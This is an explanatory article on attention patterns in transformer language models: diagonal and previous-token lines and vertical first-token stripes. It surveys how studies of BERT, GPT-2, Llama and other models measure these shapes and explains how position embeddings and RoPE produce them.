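# Attention patterns in transformer heads: diagonals, previous-token attention and vertical stripes

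## What is an attention map, and how are its shapes read?

A transformer is a neural network that treats text as a sequence of short pieces and moves information between them through a mechanism called attention. Nearly all current language models are transformers. Attention is carried out by units called heads. GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 144 heads, and larger models have thousands. For each piece of the text, every head computes weights over the pieces it can draw on. An attention map is the grid of these weights for one head on one text. A few shapes recur in these maps. Diagonal lines appear when each piece attends to itself or to the piece a fixed distance back, and vertical stripes appear when nearly all pieces attend to the same one, often the very first.

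Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need* and printed example attention maps in an appendix. They reported that many heads appeared to follow the syntax and meaning of the sentence, and they suggested that attention might make models easier to interpret. Judging that suggestion requires understanding some of the arithmetic behind the maps.

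### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

The pieces, called tokens, are words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, typically of about 50,000 entries. The model first looks up a vector for each token. It then keeps one vector per position, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this vector as the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. In GPT-2 small, it is 768 numbers long and passes through 12 layers. Each layer has 12 attention heads, which run in parallel, followed by a feed-forward block. Every head and every block takes its input from the residual stream and adds its output back.

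The feed-forward block works on each position separately, so attention heads are the only components that carry information from one position to another. Nanda stresses this in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, and cautions that heads move information between positions, not between words. After a few layers, the vector at the position of "cat" may hold a good deal of information about the rest of the sentence. A high weight in the column for "cat" therefore means only that the head reads from that position, and what it reads may have nothing to do with cats.

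### How a head computes its weights

Each head has learned matrices W_Q, W_K and W_V, which turn the residual-stream vector x_i at position i into a query q_i, a key k_i and a value v_i. (Models also rescale x_i before this step; the formulas here leave that out.) The query of the attending token and the key of a candidate token determine the weight between them, and the values are what the head then averages:

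A_ij = softmax_j(q_i·k_j / √d)

o_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j

Here i is the attending token, j is the attended token, and d is the length of the query and key vectors (64 in GPT-2 small). Dividing by √d keeps the scores from getting too large. Vaswani and colleagues noted that if the components of q and k are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product of q and k has variance d. They suspected that large dot products would push the softmax into a region where training makes little progress.

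The softmax exponentiates each score and divides the result by the sum of the exponentials in its row. Suppose the token "cat" can attend to three tokens, including itself, and the scaled scores are 0, 2.08 and 0. The exponentials are about 1, 8 and 1, so the weights are about 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. Adding the same number to all three scores would not change the weights, which depend only on the differences between scores. If all three scores were equal, however low, each token would get a third of the weight.

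Every row of an attention map sums to one, whatever the text, so each token must attend to something even when no candidate is a good match. Much of the dispute over vertical stripes concerns what it means when this weight goes to the same token in row after row.

### The mask, special tokens and word order

GPT-style models learn to predict the next token, so a token must not attend to later ones. Vaswani and colleagues enforced this by setting the scores of all later positions to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights exactly zero. This causal mask empties the upper right half of the map, leaving one open cell in the first row, two in the second, and so on. The first token can attend only to itself, so the first row is always a 1 followed by zeros. The first column is the only one open in every row.

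BERT, which Google released in 2018 to analyse text rather than continue it, has no such mask. Vig (2019) states in *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* that the softmax for position i runs over the first i tokens in GPT-2 and over the whole input in BERT. BERT's maps therefore fill the whole square and can contain a line just above the main diagonal, where each token attends to the next one.

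Many models also add special tokens, commonly a beginning-of-sequence marker (BOS), that don't represent any part of the text. BERT puts a classification token (CLS) at the start and a separator (SEP) after each segment. Even similar models differ. Nanda notes that Meta trained OPT, its family of GPT-like models, with a BOS token, while GPT-2 was trained without one. A stripe in the first column may therefore show attention to a special token in one model and to the first word of the text in another.

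The formula for A_ij does not depend on where i and j are in the sequence, so without a mask, shuffling the input would only shuffle the output in the same way. *A Survey of Transformers* (2021) observes that this is no longer true of masked attention. The causal mask therefore provides some information about order, but most models also encode position explicitly. GPT-2 learns an embedding vector for each position during training and adds it to the token's vector before the first layer, so queries and keys can depend on position as well as content.

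More recent models usually use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which Su, Lu and colleagues (2021) proposed in *RoFormer*. *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) lists it as the most common strategy for standard attention. RoPE rotates each query and key by angles proportional to position. The rotation leaves their lengths unchanged, as *Higher-Dimensional Rotary Position Embedding* (2026) notes, and makes position affect the score only through the distance between the two tokens, which is one possible cause of a diagonal.

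### Where a head looks and what it copies

One more matrix completes the head. The output matrix W_O converts the average o_i into a vector as long as the residual stream, and the model adds the result at position i. Written in full, the head's contribution there is

Σ_j A_ij W_O W_V x_j

Elhage and colleagues point out that this expression splits cleanly in two. W_Q and W_K determine the weights A_ij, and so where the head attends, while W_V and W_O determine what it copies from there. To show that the halves are independent, they propose a thought experiment in which one runs the model, records every head's map, and then runs the model again with those maps held fixed. In the small attention-only models they study, the output of the second run is a linear function of the input tokens, because all the nonlinearity is in the computation of the maps. Similarly, changing W_V and W_O in a single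 head would not change its own map on that text at all, though it would probably change the maps of later layers.

An attention map thus shows only one half of a head, the attention weights. The vector W_O W_V x_j depends only on j, so every token that attends to j receives the same vector, scaled by its own attention weight. A vertical stripe of equal weights adds the same vector at every position along it. That vector may be large or close to zero, depending on the value vector, which the map does not show.

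The name of a head type may describe only its attention pattern, or also its effect on the output. A previous-token head attends mostly to the token just before the current one, and Nanda stresses that the name implies nothing about the head's output. The label is also loose, so a head that puts 0.8 of its attention on the previous token and 0.2 on the current one still qualifies. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to the token that followed it. In Nanda's usage, a head is an induction head only if it also raises the predicted probability of the token it attends to.

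### Two maps of one sentence

Take the five tokens BOS, "the", "cat", "sat", "down" in a model with a causal mask. The weights below are invented for illustration. Rows are attending tokens, columns are attended tokens, and a dash marks a cell that the mask closes. The first map belongs to a previous-token head:

| | BOS | the | cat | sat | down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOS | 1.00 | – | – | – | – |
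| the | 0.80 | 0.20 | – | – | – |
| cat | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | – | – |
| sat | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.10 | – |
| down | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.05 |

The second has a vertical stripe on the first token:

| | BOS | the | cat | sat | down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOS | 1.00 | – | – | – | – |
| the | 0.80 | 0.20 | – | – | – |
| cat | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | – | – |
| sat | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | – |
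| down | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The cells in which a token attends to itself form the main diagonal. A line of high weights parallel to it is called a slash pattern. In the first map, the high weights lie one step below the main diagonal, on the first sub-diagonal. The simplest score for a previous-token head is the mean of that sub-diagonal, which is (0.80 + 0.80 + 0.80 + 0.80) / 4 = 0.80 for the first map and (0.80 + 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.05) / 4 = 0.25 for the second.

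The corresponding score for a stripe on the first token is the mean of the first column. It is (1.00 + 4 × 0.80) / 5 = 0.84 for the second map and (1.00 + 0.80 + 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.05) / 5 = 0.40 for the first.

The top two rows raise that score to 0.40, which is surprisingly high for a head with no stripe. The first token can attend only to itself, so its weight must be 1. In the second row, the previous token is also the first token, so the two shapes coincide and the rows for "the" are identical in the two maps. Without these two rows, the sub-diagonal averages 0.80 in the first map and 0.07 in the second, and the pattern is reversed for the first column.

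The problem fades in long texts, but it still matters for published thresholds. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) use the same column mean to detect an attention sink, a position that draws far more attention than others from many tokens, whatever its function. The term comes from Xiao and colleagues (2023). Gu and colleagues count a head if its average attention to the first token exceeds 0.3, and the sink rate is the share of a model's heads that count. They acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose the threshold. They also found that the rate tends to fall as texts get longer, so they compare models at a fixed length, such as 64 tokens. At 64 tokens, a head with all its weight on the previous token would have a column mean of 2/64, or about 0.03, for the first token. On five tokens, the previous-token head above would be counted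 as a sink.

Other groups use different cutoffs. *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention* (Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues, 2026) labels a head a sink when BOS receives at least 40% of its total attention. It has a separate category for heads that combine a sink with a line below the diagonal. Its formal definition applies to single tokens rather than whole maps, so it can describe a head that attends to BOS from some words and does something else from others. Averaging over a column makes such a head look like a weak stripe.

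The widely used TransformerLens module *transformer_lens.head_detector* computes, by default, the fraction of a head's total attention that falls on a chosen set of cells. For the previous-token line in the first map, this gives 3.2 / 5 = 0.64, which is lower than the sub-diagonal mean because the total includes the first row. The module can also ignore attention to BOS, but the resulting score can be misleading. On a long text, a head with 95% of its attention on BOS and the rest on the previous token would score close to 1.

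### From shape to function

Scores of this kind classify maps. To find out whether a head matters, researchers use ablation, in which they disable or alter a component of the model and measure how much worse its predictions get. In the simplest version, the experimenter replaces one head's output with zeros, lets the remaining layers run and compares the predictions with those of the intact model. *Attention Heads of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this removal from activation patching, which substitutes activations from elsewhere, such as a run on a different text. An experimenter can also edit only the map, for instance by deleting the stripe and rescaling each row to sum to one, which tests the stripe rather than the whole head. A small loss doesn't prove that the ablated part is unimportant, because another head may attend to the same token and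 do the same job.

The attention weights alone do not show what a head does. A shape in the map could mean that the head is routing information to where a later layer uses it, gathering information in one place, or inactive on that text. Attention to the first token, for example, has been described in opposite ways. Vig, looking at GPT-2, took it to be probably "null" attention, and Nanda describes BOS as a resting position for heads that are in effect switched off. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) lists the same shape under "broadcast patterns", a name that suggests a token sending something to all the others. Diagonals are also ambiguous. A head that attends to the current token might be processing it further, but Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some such heads delete information from the residual stream.

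## Which shapes recur, how common are they and in which layers?

Systematic counts of these shapes began in 2019 with studies of BERT. BERT-base has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so one text produces 144 attention maps. That was few enough for researchers to inspect by eye, and many of the categories now in use come from those inspections.

### Five classes of map in BERT

Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, sorted BERT's attention maps into five classes. Vertical maps have stripes, mainly in the CLS and SEP columns. Diagonal maps have lines beside the main diagonal, because each token attends to the previous or next one. Mixed maps combine stripes and diagonals. Block maps have two filled squares along the main diagonal, because the input has two sentences and tokens attend mostly within their own. Heterogeneous maps vary with the input and have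 no distinct structure.

To estimate how common each class is, they labelled about 400 maps by hand, 30% of them vertical, and trained a small image classifier on the labels. It reached an F1 score of 0.86, where 1 means no false alarms and no misses. They then applied it to copies of BERT fine-tuned, or trained further, on seven language tasks. Depending on the task, it classified 32% to 61% of maps as heterogeneous, leaving 39% to 68% as stripes, diagonals and blocks.

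Kovaleva and colleagues treat the heterogeneous share as an upper bound on the share of heads that could be tracking grammar or meaning, since a map without a fixed shape may track neither. *A Primer in BERTology* (Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky, 2020), a survey of research on BERT, puts the heterogeneous share at less than half, which is too low for the task where it was 61%.

The lowest and highest shares, 32% for MRPC and 61% for QQP, come from similar tasks. In MRPC, the model judges whether two sentences are paraphrases, and in QQP, whether two questions from Quora mean the same thing. However, the QQP dataset is about 70 times larger, and QQP was the only task for which fine-tuning did not change the last two layers most. The amount of fine-tuning may therefore affect the shares more than the kind of task does, but Kovaleva and colleagues did not test this.

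They expected some stripes to mark linguistically important words, so they measured how much attention each head gave to nouns, verbs, pronouns, subjects, objects and negations. Fine-tuning made some heads attend more to nouns, direct objects or negations, but the attention on these words was negligible compared with that on CLS and SEP. On every task, attention to CLS was stronger in earlier layers and attention to SEP was stronger in later ones.

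### Clustering heads by distance

Hand-made classes depend on what the person labelling the maps happens to notice. Guan, Leng and Li (2020), in *How Far Does BERT Look At*, let an algorithm form the groups instead. They used BERT-large, which has 24 layers of 16 heads, in a version fine-tuned for question answering. For each of the 384 heads, they averaged 21 numbers over 1,000 texts. Sixteen of these measure attention to tokens in successive bands of distance, one measures attention to the current token, and four measure attention to CLS, SEP, commas and full stops. They then grouped the heads with k-means, an algorithm that divides points into a chosen number of clusters, here four:

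| Cluster | Share of heads | Where it mainly occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Dense (attention spread over long distances) | 26.04% | first layers |
| Diagonal (short distances, with a few stripes) | 25.56% | almost all layers |
| Dense and vertical | 34.11% | middle layers |
| Vertical | 13.28% | higher layers |

The published shares add up to only 99%, so at least one is probably a misprint. The clusters are fairly robust. When Guan and colleagues refitted the algorithm on random halves of the data, about 95% of heads stayed in the same cluster, and another clustering method gave similar results. Three or five clusters were also stable, but people could not interpret them, so the choice of four depended partly on human judgement.

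The 21 numbers also limit which shapes the algorithm can find. Each band adds up attention in both directions, so the algorithm cannot distinguish a head that attends to the previous token from one that attends to the next. Each band also covers a sixteenth of the text, or 20 tokens in a passage of 320, so a "diagonal" head in this study is one that attends locally, and its map may not contain a sharp line.

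### How BERT's maps change from layer to layer

Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, applied a much stricter criterion to diagonals. They ran BERT-base, without fine-tuning, on 1,000 random Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens and averaged each head's attention to the previous, current and next token. Most heads attended little to the current token. Four heads, in layers 2, 4, 7 and 8, put more than half of their attention on the previous token. Five others, two in layer 2 and one each in layers 1, 3 and 6, put more than half on the next token.

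These nine heads make up 6% of the total, whereas the diagonal cluster of Guan and colleagues contains about a quarter of their heads. The models and definitions both differ. A sharp line one step from the main diagonal is a much stricter criterion than a preference for nearby tokens, so estimates of how common diagonals are depend heavily on the criterion.

Attention to special tokens was much heavier. Clark and colleagues found that heads in early layers often attend to CLS, heads in middle layers to SEP, and heads in the deepest layers to full stops and commas. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of all attention goes to SEP, compared with about 1/64 if attention were spread evenly over a 128-token passage containing two SEP tokens.

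Kovaleva and colleagues found attention to SEP in the later layers too, but they did not measure attention to punctuation, so they could not have seen the shift to full stops and commas. Their models were also fine-tuned. CLS and SEP come in the same order in both profiles, but it is unclear how general the final shift to punctuation is.

Clark and colleagues also computed the entropy of each head's attention, which is low when a token attends to one position and high when it attends to many. Some heads, especially in the lower layers, had very high entropy and typically put at most 10% of their attention on any single token. The first layer contains both such heads and a head that mostly attends to the next token. In the last layer, attention became broad again, but only from the CLS token. Its average entropy there was 3.89 nats, equivalent to an even spread over about 49 tokens.

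### The previous-token diagonal in GPT-2

Researchers usually look for previous-token heads in GPT-style models by averaging each diagonal of the attention map over many prompts and seeing which has the highest mean. In GPT-2 small, the diagonal just below the main one has the highest mean in 69 of the 144 heads.

This criterion is loose because it requires only that the previous token receive more attention, on average, than a token at any other fixed distance. A head can meet it while giving most of its attention to other tokens. The heads that qualify also vary in how much they attend to the previous token. Counting layers and heads from 0, head 11 in layer 4 gives it about 99% of its attention, while head 3 in layer 3 gives it about 67%.

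GPT-2's main previous-token heads are in layers 2 to 4 of its 12 layers, which are numbered 0 to 11. A weaker preference for the previous token is far more widespread. It appears in 69 heads, which must span at least six layers because each layer has 12 heads. Whether the diagonal counts as an early-layer shape in GPT-2 therefore depends on how strong it has to be. Slash patterns also occur at longer distances, but neither group includes them.

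### From broad to concentrated attention in Llama

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *PyramidKV*, studied whole layers instead of single heads because they wanted to reduce the memory used during text generation. As a language model generates text, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a cache, which becomes very large for long inputs. If the higher layers attend to only a few tokens, they could use a smaller cache.

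In one study, researchers gave a model from Llama, Meta's family of open models, a question together with several documents, and averaged the attention maps of all heads in each of layers 0, 6, 12, 18, 24 and 30. In layer 0, attention was spread almost evenly over the whole input. From layer 6 to layer 18, tokens attended mainly within their own document. In layers 24 and 30, attention was concentrated on a few tokens, which appear as vertical stripes.

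The evidence for this profile is limited because the published maps cover one example and six layers. Averaging over heads also hides differences between them. If half the heads in a layer have a sharp diagonal and half have a stripe, the average shows a fainter version of both, as it would if every head had a mixed map.

PyramidKV, the compression method based on the profile, provides an indirect test. It gives lower layers larger caches than higher layers, while SnapKV, an earlier method, gives every layer a cache of the same size. The two methods otherwise select tokens in much the same way. With an average of 64 cached tokens per layer, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 34.76 with PyramidKV and 33.05 with SnapKV on a collection of long-text tasks.

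However, most of this difference comes from one question-classification task, on which the scores were 58.0 and 38.5. PyramidKV did worse than SnapKV on all three tasks that involve answering questions from several documents. These tasks are the closest to the example in which Cai and colleagues observed the profile, so the result gives little reason to think that the profile is general.

### Searching for shapes automatically

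Larger models have too many heads to inspect by eye, and a fixed list of shapes can miss new ones. In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) treated attention maps as images and trained a vision model to fill in missing patches. The maps came from three sizes of StarCoder2, a family of models for writing code, which have 720, 1,152 and 1,920 heads. Because a few tokens receive most of the weight, the vision model failed to reconstruct the missing patches until the researchers took the logarithm of the weights.

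They then collected maps while StarCoder2 completed Java code in ten kinds of task, such as predicting a variable name or a closing bracket. As a control, they added inputs made of random tokens. An algorithm clustered about 110,000 maps for each head separately, using the vision model's description of them.

Many of the clusters contained familiar shapes, including diagonals, vertical stripes and mixtures of the two. Katzy and colleagues also found squares with bright diagonals, which recurred at different sizes and which they had not seen in earlier work. On random tokens, the squares disappeared and few other clear structures remained. The squares may therefore depend on the structure of real code, but Katzy and colleagues leave this to future research.

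Many heads in the study had more than one shape. Most heads in the smallest model had only a few clusters, while many in the middle-sized model had a wide variety, particularly in later layers. The largest model had fewer of these varied heads than the middle-sized one, so variety does not simply increase with size. The study clustered each head's patterns separately, so it gives no overall share of diagonal or striped heads.

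*Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests the opposite for Gemma-3-4B, an open Google model whose individual heads appeared to keep their shape whatever the input. The logarithm may explain part of this difference. It makes faint weights visible, so two maps dominated by the same stripe can look alike to a person and still fall into different clusters.

Other recent work uses different criteria instead of a list of shapes. The project *Motifs in Attention Patterns of Large Language Models* computes a set of hand-designed features for each map to measure how similar two heads are, even across models. *Why Attention Patterns Exist* (2026) classifies patterns by how they change over time, and distinguishes re-access, sequential and seasonal patterns from unpredictable ones. Heads that search the whole text for relevant information would have unpredictable patterns.

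*Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) classifies heads by whether the current token, the first token or some other token most often receives the most attention. Heads tended to keep the same label across different collections of text, but the proportions of the three types varied with the model's architecture. Percentages measured in BERT or GPT-2 therefore may not hold for current models.

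### Are diagonals early and stripes late?

People often summarize these findings as a rule that heads attend to nearby tokens in early layers and to special tokens in late ones. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks*, for example, says that early-layer attention lies near the diagonal and compares it to n-grams, the short sequences of adjacent words that older language models counted.

Strict previous-token heads fit the rule fairly well. In GPT-2 small, the main ones are in layers 2 to 4. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) found a similar arrangement in a model that uses latent attention, a newer design in which each token's keys and values come from one compressed vector. The paper scored all 192 of the model's heads on 50 short passages from children's stories. The previous-token heads were in layers 1 to 5, and all five induction heads were in layer 12. BERT fits less well, because two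 of its four previous-token heads are in layers 7 and 8 of 12.

The rule is misleading for the early layers as a whole, because many of their heads attend broadly. *ART* (2026) classifies heads in the first two layers of language models as uniform (attending almost equally to all earlier tokens), local, or scattered (in between). *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* likewise finds Gemma-3-4B's uniform heads mainly in lower layers, such as layer 2. Some early-layer heads are local, but averaging over heads, as PyramidKV does, can hide them completely.

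The most detailed test of the rule is in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* by Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025). They measured every layer of six models, ranging from 410 million to 8 billion parameters, on about 7,500 mathematical word problems, and found similar results on code, ordinary prose and harder mathematics. In the three phases they describe, attention is broad in roughly the first 20% of layers, concentrated on the first token from there to about 85% of the model's depth, and sharply local in the remaining layers.

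This order is nearly the reverse of the rule. In the final phase, heads that attend to the current or previous token replace stripes. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* also reports diagonals in deeper layers of Gemma-3-4B, and Guan and colleagues' diagonal cluster extended through almost all layers of BERT-large.

The evidence for late previous-token heads is weaker than the evidence for late local attention in general. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues used three main scores besides the sink rate. The first, row entropy, drops sharply after the first few layers, but it is low for stripes, main diagonals and previous-token lines alike. The second measures how concentrated attention is in a few columns. It detects stripes and is zero for a head that attends only to the current token. The third compares attention to the first token with attention to the current one. None of the three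 isolates attention to the previous token, so the study relies on example maps for that shape.

The models that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues compared also include exceptions. Gemma 7B has heads that attend to the current token in both early and late layers, and Bloom 1.7B returns to broad attention near its final layer. They attribute Bloom's behavior to its lack of RoPE, which all the other models in the comparison use. This is plausible, but Bloom differs from the other models in more than its position encoding.

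For current models, the least accurate part of the rule is the claim that stripes appear in late layers. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) tracked attention to the first token in Llama-2-7B and found a sudden rise around layer 2. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) recorded the layer where the first-token stripe begins in many models, some of which appear below. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that this layer is fixed for each model, regardless of the prompt.

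| Model | Layer at which the stripe begins | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* |
| Llama-2-7B | about 2 | *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* |
| Qwen3-0.6B and 1.7B | 2 | *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* |
| Pythia 410M | 5 | Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues |
| Qwen3-4B and 8B | 6 | *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* |

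Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so its stripe is present almost from the start. The exact numbers depend on the definition. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) reports that the stripe in Qwen3-4B becomes prominent after layer 7, not at layer 6. With the usual threshold of 0.3, 70% of heads from layer 1 onwards in that model count as sinks, as do 85% of heads from layer 8 onwards. With a threshold of 0.4, these figures fall to 61% and 73%.

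The early start in Llama-2-7B is hard to reconcile with PyramidKV, which reports concentrated attention only after layer 18 of a Llama model. Some of the discrepancy may arise because a stripe one token wide is easy to overlook in a picture of a map with thousands of columns. New stripes can also appear in later layers, as in Qwen3-4B and 8B, where tokens other than the first become sinks at layer 16.

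Once the stripe appears, its strength in later layers varies by model family. *ValueDiff* (2026) measured the sink rate in each layer of 11 open models, again with a threshold of 0.3. The rate was high in every layer of the Llama models and intermediate in Qwen3, Gemma 2 and Gemma 3. In Qwen2.5-3B, it rose and fell sharply from layer to layer. It was close to zero throughout Qwen3.5 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, whose attention mechanisms include features that reduce the need for a sink.

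The stripe can be stronger in some layers than in others even when every layer has a high sink rate. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) uses a threshold of 0.8 for Llama 3.1 and describes the middle layers as much more active than the others, meaning that fewer of their heads count as sinks. The two results are compatible because a head that gives the first token half of its attention passes the lower threshold but fails the higher one. Still, Llama 3.1 does not fit well with the idea that stripes occur mainly in the middle layers of a model.

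*Before Attention Sinks Form* (2026) reports that Gemma forms sinks early and strengthens them later, Llama's sinks have reached their full level by the first layer measured, and Qwen3.6 repeatedly moves in and out of sink-like states.

GPT-OSS shows how a model's design can distort such a profile. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found stripes on the first token in its 20-billion-parameter version, especially in the middle layers, whereas *ValueDiff* reports a sink rate near zero. GPT-OSS alternates between full-attention layers, where a token can attend to all the preceding text, and windowed layers, where it can attend only to a window of recent tokens. In a windowed layer, tokens beyond the length of the window can't attend to the first token, so its weight is zero for them. *Before Attention Sinks Form* therefore compares GPT-OSS only at the full-attention layers. In the windowed layers,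 the mask prevents a stripe on the first token from continuing through a long text, so its absence doesn't show where the head would attend without the mask.

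## How does a head find the previous token, or the token a fixed distance back?

In a previous-token head, each query must match the key one position back, whatever token is there, so the queries and keys must contain some information about position. GPT-2's learned position embeddings and the RoPE used in most recent models produce the same diagonal line on the attention map in quite different ways.

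### Learned positions in GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small has 1,024 position embeddings, one for each position in the longest text it can process. Plotted in their three most important dimensions, they form a helix on which neighbouring positions lie close together. The obvious way to build a previous-token head would be to match each position's embedding with the one before it.

One test counts against this explanation. It replaces the position embeddings with averages over groups of ten, so that ten consecutive positions share one vector. A head that relied on neighbouring embeddings could then no longer pick out the previous token. Yet the attention maps of the three main previous-token heads, L2H2, L3H3 and L4H11 (numbered by layer, then head), hardly change, and neither do the model's predictions. Performance starts to break down only with groups of about 50 or 100.

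The precise information about order comes from the causal mask. Some heads in the first layers spread their attention almost evenly over all the tokens so far, which makes their output a running average. This average changes with each new token, so later layers can distinguish positions even when their embeddings are identical. Suppose one component of the embedding is 0 for positions 1 to 10 and 1 for positions 11 to 20. Its running average is 1/11 at position 11, 2/12 at position 12 and 3/13 at position 13.

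Feeding the model one token repeated 1,024 times isolates this computed position signal. The content is the same at every position, so any differences between the residual-stream vectors must reflect position. By layer 2, these differences trace a second helix, which lies in nearly the same three dimensions as the original but has a different shape. The choice of repeated token makes very little difference.

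L2H2 turns the signal into a previous-token line indirectly. Its query points in the direction the helix is heading, rather than at the previous position on it, so near the current token, each token scores higher than the one before it. This alone would favour future tokens, but the mask removes them. The current token would then have the highest score, but L2H2 also lowers the score of any token that matches the current one. The current token always matches itself, so the previous token ends up with the highest score.

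The scores below are invented to show the steps:

| | Three back | Two back | Previous | Current | Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score rising with position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| After lowering the current token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| After the mask | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | −∞ |
| Attention weight | 9% | 24% | 64% | 3% | 0% |

A gentler slope would leave more attention on earlier tokens, and the real maps of L2H2 and L3H3 are indeed rather messy. Before the mask and the softmax, the scores of six early heads, including these two, show a dark line on the main diagonal, where the current token scores low. Averaging the computed position signal in groups of ten just before L2H2 badly disrupts its map, but averaging the original embeddings does not.

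L4H11, whose line is much cleaner, raises the score of the previous token directly. Its scores have a bright line one step below the main diagonal and no dark line on the diagonal itself. This requires information that identifies the previous token, which the early heads have already written into the residual stream. L4H11 appears to combine their blurred signals into a sharp one.

Two interventions support this reading. Averaging the computed position signal just before L4H11 does little damage to its map. Preventing every fifth position from attending to the one before it in layers 0 to 3 disrupts L4H11's line, even with the position embeddings intact. The evidence consists mostly of example maps, and it is stronger for L4H11's dependence on earlier heads than for how L4H11 combines them.

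The mechanism works less well when the same token occurs twice in a row, because lowering the current token's score also lowers the previous one's. L4H11 also works less well in these cases, as we would expect if it relies on the early heads.

A model with learned position embeddings doesn't need this indirect route. *The previous token head and the "look-back-two" head* examines a two-layer attention-only model whose previous-token head is in the first layer, where no earlier head could have prepared a signal. Given only position embeddings, the head at position 8 gives nearly all its attention to position 7. Given only token embeddings, it attends to BOS. Given both, it splits most of its attention between BOS and the previous token, and gives about 0.07 each to the current token and the one two back.

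A second head in the same layer attends mainly to the token two back, but less sharply. With position embeddings alone, it puts 0.59 of its attention on that token, 0.28 on the token one back and about 0.10 on the token three back. Adding the token embeddings makes the peak even less sharp.

### Rotating the query by one step

RoPE allows a more direct construction. It splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as an arrow in a plane, and rotates the arrow by an angle equal to the token's position times a fixed frequency. In the original design, the fastest pair rotates by 1 radian, or about 57 degrees, per token, and the slowest by roughly 1/10,000 of a radian. Gemma 7B has 128 pairs in each head.

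*Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?* (Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues, 2024) showed how to build a previous-token head from these rotations. The construction makes all keys identical before RoPE acts, and makes every query a copy of that key rotated back by one step.

In a simple example, RoPE turns a single pair of dimensions by 1 radian per token. Before RoPE, every key points in direction 0 and every query in direction −1. At position 5, RoPE turns the query by 5 radians, so it points in direction 4, the same direction as the key at position 4. The keys at positions 3 and 5 are each 1 radian off. The angle between the query and a key r positions back is r − 1, so the logit, the score that enters the softmax, is the product of their lengths times cos(r − 1).

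With a product of 10, the logit is 10·cos(r − 1). The table compares it with the logit of a head that divides the same total between this pair and a second one turning by half a radian per token, which gives 5·cos(r − 1) + 5·cos((r − 1)/2):

| Distance r | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One frequency | 5.4 | 10.0 | 5.4 | −4.2 | −9.9 | −6.5 | 2.8 | 9.6 |
| Two frequencies | 7.1 | 10.0 | 7.1 | 0.6 | −4.6 | −5.3 | −2.6 | −0.1 |

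With only distances 0 to 3 available, the single frequency gives the previous token about 98% of the attention. With distances 0 to 7, this falls to about 59%, and distance 7 gets 40%. Distance 7 is six steps beyond the match, and those steps turn the arrows by 6 radians, nearly a full turn of 6.28, so they almost line up again.

The second frequency fixes this because its arrow has made only about half a turn by then and points almost the opposite way, which raises the previous token's share to 90%. Most of the remainder goes to distances 0 and 2, which the slower pair separates less well from distance 1. If each pair contributes 10 instead of 5, the previous token's share exceeds 99%.

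With two frequencies, the problem still recurs, but at a greater distance. At distance 14, the fast arrow has made about two turns since the match and the slow one about one, so the five-plus-five logit rises back to 9.4. Adding more frequencies can push these near-repeats farther away, because all the arrows must then return to nearly the same alignment at once.

The construction works for any distance Δ, because rotating the query back by Δ steps moves the peak to that distance and produces a slash pattern there. Barbero and colleagues use this to question a common explanation of RoPE, that it makes attention fade with distance. Su and colleagues gave this decay as a reason for the design. The decay occurs when queries and keys point the same way before rotation, but when they are independent and random, the expected score is zero at every distance.

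### How sharp can the line be?

Barbero and colleagues also proved that the line can be arbitrarily sharp. For any maximum text length N and any tolerance ε, some choice of queries and keys makes each token after the first put more than 1 − ε of its attention on the previous token. They proved the same for a head that attends to the current token.

The proof uses two facts. First, no whole number of steps at a RoPE frequency adds up to an exact number of full turns, so distance 1 always has the highest logit, though sometimes by a tiny margin. Second, lengthening the queries and keys multiplies every margin by the same factor, which concentrates the softmax on the previous token. In the single-frequency example with distances 0 to 7 available, raising the product of the lengths from 10 to 100 restores the previous token's share to about 98%.

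Increasing the query and key lengths alone is inefficient. At distance 45, the single arrow is 44 radians past the match, which is within 0.02 radians of seven full turns, so it almost lines up again. To keep 98% of the attention on the previous token rather than that one, the product of the query and key lengths would have to be about 25,000. Using several frequencies is far more effective. The theorem shows only that suitable queries and keys exist, not that training will find them.

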